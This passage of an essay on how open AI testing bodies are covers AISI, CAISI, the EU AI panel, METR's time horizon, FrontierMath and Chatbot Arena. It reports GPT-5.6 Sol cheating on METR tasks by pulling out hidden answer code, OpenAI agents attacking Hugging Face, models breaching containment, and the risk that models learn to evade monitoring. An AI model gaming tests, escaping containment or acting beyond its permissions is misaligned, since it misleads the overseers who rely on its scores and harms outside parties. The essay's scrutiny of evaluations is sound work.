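The hardest problem is that developers give AISI access voluntarily. A developer that AISI embarrasses may refuse to hand over its next model, and then the government would know less about new dangers. This is a serious practical concern, but if AISI published only the results that developers were comfortable with, the companies under test would influence what the public learns. The overall picture could then be too favourable even if each report were accurate. The Mythos Preview report doesn't show whether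 this happens, because Anthropic had already announced the alarming abilities it describes. Developers also have something to lose by withdrawing, because customers and governments would ask why.

### How a testing institute could publish more

The simplest remedy is a summary with fixed contents. AISI could promise to state in every report the number of tasks and attempts, the budget, the dates of access, the state of the safeguards, whether the developer read a draft and what changes it requested. It could also list every completed test, including those whose results stay secret, so that outsiders could see how many results were withheld. If a developer accepted these terms before testing began, the results couldn't influence its decision to accept them. The EU similarly requires companies to report food safety studies in advance.

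Readers would still have to trust the summary. Outside reviewers with security clearance could read the tasks and transcripts and state publicly whether the summary was fair, much as an independent team reanalysed the confidential records of the Six Cities study. AISI should not choose the reviewers alone, and they would need to be free to publish disagreements, though suitable people would be hard to find.

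Delayed release suits hacking tests best, because a working attack loses much of its value once developers have fixed the flaw and users have installed the update. Instructions for making a pathogen may never become safe to publish. Where delay works, AISI should set the date or condition for release in advance. Otherwise officials keep a lot of discretion over when to publish, as with the promise to publish SAGE's advice "as and when appropriate".

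### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce. In 2025 it evaluated models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that lets anyone download its models. CAISI therefore didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation and had little reason to worry about losing access or revealing the company's secrets.

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. CAISI announced that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. MeriTalk reports that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, called the test an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". Given that description, readers will reasonably wonder whether his staff were free to find that DeepSeek's models were better.

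The oldest DeepSeek model tested, R1, came out in January 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-5 in August, so part of the gap between them reflects seven months of progress across the industry. Comparing GPT-5 with DeepSeek's V3.1, also from August, is fairer.

Winsome Marketing, a marketing agency, criticised CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's models for using some benchmarks that CAISI had developed for it with other federal agencies, which made independent checks harder. That is true of those benchmarks, but anyone with enough computing power can download the models and rerun the public benchmarks. Winsome also objected to the finding that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models, because CAISI didn't specify which narratives it had tested or how it judged accuracy. This second criticism matters more, because deciding that a political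 statement is misleading takes judgement. CAISI had explained at least how it ran the ability tests, since its later evaluation of another Chinese model referred readers to a methodology section in the DeepSeek report, but anyone who doubted the political finding would still want to see the list of narratives.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4, published in May 2026, is easier to assess. CAISI used nine benchmarks, identified the two that were held out from developers, and explained in an appendix how it compared the models. It estimated that V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. It also found V4 more cost-efficient than the most competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks. That result was awkward for CAISI's parent department, which had celebrated DeepSeek's higher costs the year before, so publishing it is some evidence of independence.

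That independence may not be secure. The *CAISI Letter* from Senator Budd's office (June 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal article headlined "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow". The headline doesn't show whether the restrictions affect publication. But if officials can limit a testing body's work at short notice, a written duty to publish would give outsiders a rule to hold them to.

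### The EU panel's rules on openness

The EU has a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models. They can also send the office a "qualified alert" if they think a model poses a serious risk across the EU. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the panel's secretariat must publish the following without undue delay:

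- the members' names, CVs and declarations of interests
- their signed commitments to confidentiality and to acting in the public interest
- the panel's rules of procedure
- its opinions and recommendations, with some exceptions
- who took part in its hearings and what the hearings concluded.

Members of the EU panel can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare relevant interests, including those of close relatives, and update the declaration when these change. The AI Office can dismiss anyone who breaks these rules. The UN panel is less strict, because it includes a Google DeepMind employee and keeps declarations private. The EU's wording still leaves it unclear whether the rules exclude, say, an expert whose employer tests models for a developer for a fee.

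The rules do less to protect the panel from the Commission, which appoints the members and chooses who does each task. The AI Office helps to run the secretariat, and the panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt its rules of procedure. By the end of July 2026 the office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its Lead Scientific Adviser, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The panel's membership list includes the same name. If he holds both positions, he works for the office while sitting on a panel that is supposed to advise it independently.

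The secretariat can withhold an opinion that would disclose confidential business information, trade secrets or "strategic interests of the Union". The last category is vague, and the regulation doesn't require the secretariat to remove the confidential passages and publish the rest. It also doesn't require minutes, votes or minority views.

Alerts could be even less visible. On a panel of 60, at least 31 members must support an alert. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, and can close the alert. Alerts aren't on the list of what the secretariat must publish, and the regulation doesn't require the office to explain publicly why it closed one. Unless an alert counts as an opinion, the public might never learn that most of the EU's chosen experts thought a model was dangerous.

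The regulation is more helpful on access to companies' evidence. The member leading a task can ask the AI Office to demand documents from a developer if the task requires them and a third of the panel agrees. If the office approves, only that member and the task's contributors can see the documents, for a limited time and through a secure system. They must first explain how they will keep the documents confidential. AISI could use a similar procedure for outside reviewers of its transcripts.

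### The panel's first six months

The European Commission announced the panel's appointment on 1 June in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). It has since published the members' biographies and declarations, as the regulation requires. This panel, like the two international ones, includes Yoshua Bengio. In early November, the Commission's page for the panel listed no opinions or rules of procedure.

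The AI Office gained its powers over developers of general-purpose models on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The requests are legally binding, and developers risk a fine if their answers are incorrect or misleading. The Commission did not publicly name the companies that received the questions on safety.

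It was more open about a later set of questions. After a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. The panel first met in person on 23 November and was still working out the scope of its first projects. It is too early to judge how often the secretariat will use the exceptions for secret opinions.

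A regulator with legal powers doesn't depend on voluntary access, but a company's answer is still its own account of what happened. In an open letter, three civil society groups urge the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, including their test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The AI Office can run its own evaluation if the information it receives is insufficient. It would then have to decide what to publish, as AISI does, but without worrying that the developer would refuse to cooperate next time.

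## METR's time horizon measurements

METR is a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. It isn't part of any government and, unlike the EU's AI Office, can't demand documents from developers. It is best known for the time horizon, a figure that seems to be the basis for the UN panel's sentence about doubling. METR publishes enough about that figure for outsiders to recalculate it. It is much less open about work that depends on developers' private information, mostly because the developers insist on controlling what is published from it.

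### From timed tasks to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that METR updates with new results, describes the method, which has five steps:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The current set has 228 tasks, which take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours.
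2. It hires skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. If METR has no reliable times, someone estimates the length.
3. An AI model attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure.
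4. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
5. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

The curve's formula can be written as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is two hours and *β* is 1. On a two-hour task, *t/h* is 1 and the chance of success is 50%. On a 30-minute task, *t/h* is a quarter and the chance is 1/1.25, or 80%. On an eight-hour task it is 1/5, or 20%. This model's 80% time horizon is therefore 30 minutes. If *β* were 0.5, the curve would be flatter and the 80% horizon would be only seven and a half minutes, although the 50% horizon would still be two hours.

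METR's software searches for the values of *h* and *β* that make the model's successes and failures most likely. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, and METR gives these less weight so that one kind of problem doesn't dominate. A task in a family of 16 gets a quarter of the weight of a task that isn't similar to any other. METR then compares the horizons of leading models with their release dates to get a doubling time. In its 2025 paper, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

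The name "time horizon" misleads many people. In January one of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), explained that it isn't the length of time an AI can work independently, and that many people overstate the measurements' precision. METR's two-hour tasks are closer to what a newly hired freelancer could do in two hours than to what someone who knows the project could do. Models also do worse on messier tasks, so the UN panel's inference that agents will soon do days or weeks of programmers' work doesn't follow from the trend alone.

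### What outsiders can see

METR publishes the paper, its analysis code, the data from its runs and some details of every task. It has also published the instructions and solutions for 34 tasks, about 15% of the set, and asks that nobody train models on them. It keeps the other tasks private to reduce the risk that they end up in training data. When METR tests a model that anyone can download, it uses only hosting companies that promise not to retain the private tasks.

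METR's rule is to publish its estimate for a model once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate. It doesn't promise to test every model. Its May update named three recent ones that had no estimate, while AISI gives its readers no such list.

Other organisations can therefore check METR's work. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* republishes figures taken directly from METR's analysis, so it is not an independent check on them.

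METR also discloses weaknesses. When it enlarged its task set in January, METR (2026) reported that it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. The old set had 14 such tasks, six with measured times, so the new set relies more on estimates. This matters because long tasks largely determine where the curves of the best models cross 50%.

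The same post shows the old and new results side by side. With the new tasks, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the models were the same. METR calls this 20% faster progress, but a doubling time that is 20% shorter means growth is about 26% faster. Readers can catch this small error because METR published both doubling times. A larger problem, which METR acknowledges, is that it had no strict rule for choosing tasks, so the trend depends partly on which tasks happened to pass its checks.

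### The correction of March 2026

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Its software had been penalising steep slopes, which made every curve a little too flat. The best models pass most of METR's tasks, and there are few long tasks to show where they start to fail, so the flatter curves made their estimated 50% horizons too long. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

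METR recorded the correction in the dated list of changes on its results page. In a post on 20 March, METR (2026) gave the formulas with and without the penalty and charted the effect on every model. This was a much better correction than the IPCC's 2010 statement on the Himalayan glaciers, which did not mention the wrong date.

The post then looked for other choices that might affect the results, using Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was about 12 hours:

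- If METR pretended that the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell to nine hours. Better performance produced a worse score, because the easy failures had been flattening the curve.
- Without the public tasks, the horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from four public tasks in AI research, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them.
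- The human times are noisy. METR found that about 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are likely to be the ones whose length METR has overestimated. Allowing for this might lower the horizon by 25 to 40%, but METR is very unsure of the amount.

METR correctly concludes that most reasonable choices leave the result within its margin of error, which often spans a factor of two in both directions. But nearly all the alternatives it tried lowered the newest model's estimate, so 12 hours was probably too high. If the horizon doubles every four months, the difference between 12 hours and seven is about three months of progress. That matters little for a trend over several years, but more for claims that progress has recently sped up, because these errors mostly affect the newest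 models.

### Three values for one model

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. By cheating, METR means exploiting a fault in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) published three estimates of the 50% horizon:

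| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A run in which the model cheats doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. Counting the run as a failure underestimates the model if it could have, and counting it as a success overestimates the model if it couldn't. Discarding such runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

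METR doesn't consider any of the three measurements robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that if METR had published only the first, GPT-5.6 Sol would have looked roughly as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker than Mythos. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them. Outsiders still have to trust METR's count of the cheating, because publishing full transcripts would reveal the private tasks.

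METR nevertheless concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The trend is weak support, because evaluators test a new model to find out whether it has departed from the trend.

### Critics and replies

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* based its conclusions on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, an online essay, points out that progress in 2025 was mostly between horizons of one and four hours, where METR had only 14 tasks. The essay credits METR with publishing the details that made this count possible. It also argues that developers can see the tasks' topics and could raise their models' scores by training on similar problems, perhaps unintentionally. METR's comparison of public and private tasks wouldn't detect this, because practice on a topic would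 help with both.

One of the paper's authors answered the complaint about the number of tasks in a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a critique by someone who had helped write the tasks. The author wrote that the time horizon is easy to understand but needs a lot of data, and that the team had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. The larger task set of January 2026 reduced the uncertainty somewhat. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the margin of error fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

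Such margins are still too wide to rank two similar models. They affect the long-term trend much less, because the horizon has grown from a few minutes to many hours since early 2023, and no plausible error in the task lengths would explain a change that large.

Another objection is that METR tests little besides software and research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other benchmarks, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, though the data were less robust. So the doubling time for programming may also apply to other work, but a 12-hour horizon measured on programming tasks doesn't.

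Outsiders have also refitted METR's published data with their own statistical models. Alexander Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, replied to one such outsider that he had built a similar model. He agreed with the outsider's way of calculating the 80% horizon and welcomed the stress test. This is the kind of checking that Goldman's argument requires, because the outsider could have found that METR's numbers were wrong.

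### Who pays METR

METR's funding comes mainly from donations. It lists many of its supporters, including the Audacious Project, The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and AISI, but not the amounts they gave. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It accepts no money from AI companies and bars employees of frontier AI companies from donating or directing donations to it. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, had earlier described a looser rule, under which METR could accept employees' donations if the donors weren't senior decision-makers and the money made up less than half its funding.

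Developers give METR free use of their models. In one investigation this summer, METR used about $400,000 of credit from OpenAI. A developer that disliked METR's findings could withdraw both the credit and access to its models.

METR could be biased towards alarming results as well as in the developers' favour. It exists to give early warning of catastrophic risks, and donors who worry about those risks may be more impressed by alarming results than by dull ones. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and undertakes to disclose, in its reports on companies, any conflict it can't remove. For the time horizon, the published data and code are a better safeguard, because readers can use them whatever they think of the donors.

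### Who controls the text

Most of these safeguards no longer apply when METR works with a developer's secrets. At the strictest of its six confidentiality levels, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename, according to METR (2026). This reduces leaks but also limits how many colleagues can question the work.

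METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and says it changed no conclusion because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR's earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max includes a similar notice about OpenAI's approval.

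The terms were somewhat better in August, when two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine. It agreed in advance that they could describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states at the outset that OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. For example, METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30, so METR included labelled paraphrases of others.

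METR's investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They admit in a footnote that this influenced judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their main conclusions. Readers therefore know about the pressure, though they can't tell which passages would have been sharper without it. AISI also depends on developers' cooperation, but its report on Mythos Preview doesn't discuss how that affects what it publishes.

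METR does publish criticism, including findings that a company with a veto over conclusions might have wanted to stop. In May 2026 METR (2026) found that one of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed survey of staff. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic had set.

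### Evaluators inside the companies

In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned that testing a model before release can't show whether it has merely learned to evade the company's monitoring. Finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems, which embedded evaluators are supposed to have.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to bring in outside evaluators on these terms. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had pledged to match the commitment. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should be independent, which rules out holding shares in the company they evaluate.

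Anthropic says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. The company wants evaluators to share evidence and reasoned conclusions, but not information that would help malicious people or that is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The commercial restriction could cover much of what an evaluator would need to cite in a report on how fast Anthropic's models are improving.

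In a project that began before the pledge, Anthropic gave METR internal data and staff interviews over about 11 weeks so that METR could judge how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. On one index of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

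METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Under an approach METR had published in October, it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted evidence. The report also includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss.

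Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would show rivals how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR is worried about (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The argument is reasonable, but it also suits the company commercially. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public later that month. Investors may welcome the news that its progress has doubled, which gives readers another reason to want the evidence, even though the finding sounds like a warning.

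McCandlish described this project as separate from the embedded evaluators, so its terms may differ from theirs. If the terms are the same, the public will get METR's conclusions and a description of what is missing, but often not enough information to test the conclusions. A second evaluator with equal access could read the unredacted version and say publicly whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions, but it would need the right to publish a disagreement. Anthropic already works with several evaluators, so adding this check would reveal its secrets to few additional people.

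Altman's pledge doesn't by itself settle who will work inside OpenAI or what they may publish. The contract should at least bar OpenAI from removing a conclusion about risk, and should let evaluators report every important redaction without negotiating the wording. METR had neither protection in full when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

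## Benchmarks and leaderboards: FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena

Epoch AI, which republishes METR's time horizons, also makes its own tests. In November 2024 it launched FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, which it kept secret so that developers couldn't train models on them. But OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions, and Epoch later found errors in more than two-fifths of the problems. Anyone who quoted a FrontierMath score had been relying on Epoch to keep the problems from developers and to make sure they were sound.

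### Who paid for the problems

More than 60 mathematicians created FrontierMath's problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. They signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch told them not to email the problems or work on them in shared online editors. When Epoch announced the benchmark on 7 November 2024, the best models solved under 2% of it. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25% (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). The same day, Epoch released a fifth version of its paper, thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The first four versions had not mentioned the company.

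On 18 January 2025 a contractor complained in an online post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many mathematicians still didn't know who had paid for their work. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologized in reply and confirmed that OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions. He said the contract had barred Epoch from revealing this, or naming its funder, until around the launch of o3. Epoch had told some mathematicians that an AI laboratory was paying, without naming it, and had told others nothing. He thought Epoch should have refused any contract that stopped it from being open with the contributors.

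Epoch AI then published the main terms of its contract with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch could test any company's models on them and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else. It had asked for permission to name OpenAI before the November launch and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. But the contract never stopped Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, so Epoch can't blame OpenAI for that part of the secrecy.

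Contributors and readers were worse off whether or not any score was wrong. Some contributors thought FrontierMath would warn the public about advanced AI, and would not have wanted to help a developer build it. A November news report had explained that the problems were unpublished so that companies couldn't train on them. Readers who still believed this in December would have thought o3's score came from a test that OpenAI had never seen.

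### Did OpenAI's access change a score?

No evidence emerged that OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems, and OpenAI staff denied doing so. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed the score was legitimate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on a held-out set, whose solutions OpenAI would not have. Besiroglu had written as though this set already existed, but Glazer said Epoch was still developing it, and Epoch's official statement confirmed this. So nobody had independently checked o3's score when it made the news.

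Until then the main protection was a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. Others urged Epoch to get this in writing, but one contributor doubted it would help much, because outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had kept its word and developers often train on test material without noticing.

OpenAI could also have benefited without training on any of the problems. A commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* pointed out that a company that can run a benchmark whenever it likes can use it to build better systems faster. It can score many experimental versions of a model and keep the changes that raise the score. Some of those changes will be real improvements, and others will help only on that benchmark.

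OpenAI gets the questions but not the solutions for the 50 held-out problems, so Epoch can compare a model's score on these with its score on the other 250. If the model does much better on the 250, something is wrong. But with only 50 held-out problems, luck alone could easily produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points for a model that can solve a quarter of the problems. The comparison would therefore reveal a model that had memorised the answers, but probably not one that had gained five points by tuning.

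Later results are more reassuring about the benchmark than about o3. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 held the top score, with 87% on the three easier tiers and 88% on the hardest, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). OpenAI was the only AI company with access to the problems, so Anthropic's model did this well without it. Scores can also differ for innocent reasons. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch's staff reported that OpenAI's o3-mini scored 11% when Epoch ran it, lower than other reported scores. The higher scores may have come from more computing power, extra tools or a majority vote among several attempts.

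Epoch AI is now much more open about FrontierMath and its own funding. Its page for the hardest problems, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, and links to a statement on conflicts of interest. The page also gives the exact instructions that models receive, the limits on their work, the code and 12 sample problems. In *What is Epoch*, Epoch admits that OpenAI's access has "diminished confidence" in the results for OpenAI's models, and promises to keep ownership of its future benchmarks and treat AI companies equally. *Our funding* lists donations to Epoch of $70,000 or more with their dates and amounts, which is more than METR or the UN panel discloses about its donors.

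### Errors in a test that few people could read

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI posted a notice on the page for its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch thought most of the flags were right and promised a full human review. On 12 June it released a second version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

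Epoch called the errors small but critical. Fixing them raised every model's score but left the ranking similar. So for 19 months the benchmark had shown fairly well which model was best at mathematics but had understated how good they all were. That matters to a government that wants to know how close AI is to doing research, because it cares more about the level of ability than the ranking.

Almost nobody outside Epoch could have found these errors, because that required seeing the problems, and OpenAI was the only outsider that had most of them. Outsiders still can't check the corrections, except on the 12 public problems. Epoch could ask a few mathematicians with no tie to it or to OpenAI to check a random sample in confidence and publish how many errors they found.

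### Errors in a test that anyone could read

SWE-bench Verified is a public benchmark of 500 programming problems. Each comes from a bug or request that programmers have already resolved in one of 12 open-source projects. A model receives the description and the old code, and has to write a fix. The fix counts as correct if it passes tests that the model can't see. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having experts check 1,699 problems from an older version, with three people reviewing each. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 developers took part, and Epoch once estimated that 5–10% of the chosen problems still had errors.

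That estimate was too low. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, the company describes its audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked whatever they flagged. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on a detail that the description didn't mention. One rejected any solution without a function called "get_annotation", although a programmer could fix the problem perfectly well under another name.
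- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that the description hadn't asked for.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

This comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The true share may be higher, because OpenAI looked only at problems that were hard for o3. It would have missed tests lax enough for a wrong fix to pass.

If those 82 problems really were impossible to solve from their descriptions, a model that hadn't memorized the answers could score at most about 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%, which left little room for real progress. A model that remembered the answers could score higher. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered which version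 of the software had introduced that parameter.

OpenAI then looked for contamination more systematically. It gave GPT-5 the details of each problem and used it to question three models, GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns. One AI judge rated how much each model revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in its questions. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the task's identification number. This proves that the models' training data included some of the material. But OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks the models had memorized or how many points this added to their scores, so nobody can use the audit to correct an old score.

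OpenAI wasn't a neutral auditor, because its models compete on this benchmark. But it was criticising a benchmark it had made itself. It also names several of the problems with flawed tests, so readers can look them up and check what the tests demand.

The same post recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and OpenAI later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best scores on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents examined these, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken. Engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249 broken. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

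These cases make the choice between public and private tests look harder than it did in METR's case. Secrecy kept FrontierMath from every developer except the one that had paid for it, but it also kept readers from looking for errors. Readers could check SWE-bench Verified, but models from at least three companies had learned some of the answers. Openness didn't expose the errors quickly either, since OpenAI's audit appeared 18 months after the benchmark, almost as long as Epoch took to correct FrontierMath. Public access is of limited use if nobody has the time or money to check a test, and six engineers per problem is expensive. Checking is getting cheaper, though, because AI did much of the first pass in both Epoch's review and OpenAI's second audit.

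A benchmark can avoid the problem by asking questions that nobody has answered yet. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a benchmark of 68 public problems posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, so the benchmark needs no answer key that could leak or be wrong. The problem statements can still contain mistakes, and Epoch, which had AI translate 18 of them into Lean, warns that its staff are not experts in the language. A problem also loses its protection once someone solves it, because later models may train on the published solution, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* notes. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 proofs, which solved many of the 68 problems at once. Few subjects outside mathematics allow a computer to check whether an answer is right.

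### Ranking models by votes

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, uses questions from its visitors instead of a fixed set. A visitor types any question, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into a score for each model. LMArena, the organisation behind it, now calls itself Arena.

The score comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking chess players and other competitors. Each model *i* has a strength $\pi_i$, and its chance of beating model *j* is

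$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

A model with twice its opponent's strength should win two votes in three. The software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to scores. On the usual scale, a model with a 50-point lead should win about 57% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025), published in April 2025 by a group mostly from the AI company Cohere, is the best-known criticism of Chatbot Arena. It draws on records of two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers. The researchers also sampled about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 to identify the companies behind the anonymous models. Meta had tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had tested ten. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories. Companies could see how each version scored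 and release only the one they preferred, and the public never saw the other scores.

The researchers also found that some companies got far more data from the site than others. Developers usually see the questions put to their models in contests. Google's models had received an estimated 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 models whose weights anyone can download had together received 29.7%. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in 34% of contests, while a model from the small company Reka never appeared in more than 3.3%. The site had also almost stopped showing 205 models without announcing it, although its official list of retired models had only 47 names.

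Data from Chatbot Arena is useful to developers because visitors' questions recur. About 7% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January. To estimate how much a developer could gain, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of Arena data. Another AI model then judged each version against a Meta model on 500 questions from the site. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, and the version trained on a mix with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. That version's score on a general knowledge test fell slightly, so it had improved on Arena-style questions but not overall.

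### Why the best of 27 looks too good

Suppose a model's true score is 1,200, and each test is equally likely to score it 20 points too high or 20 points too low. A company that tests the model once gets 1,200 on average. A company that submits the same model twice under different names and keeps the higher score gets 1,220 three times out of four and 1,180 otherwise, which averages 1,210. With five copies of the same model, the average is almost 1,219.

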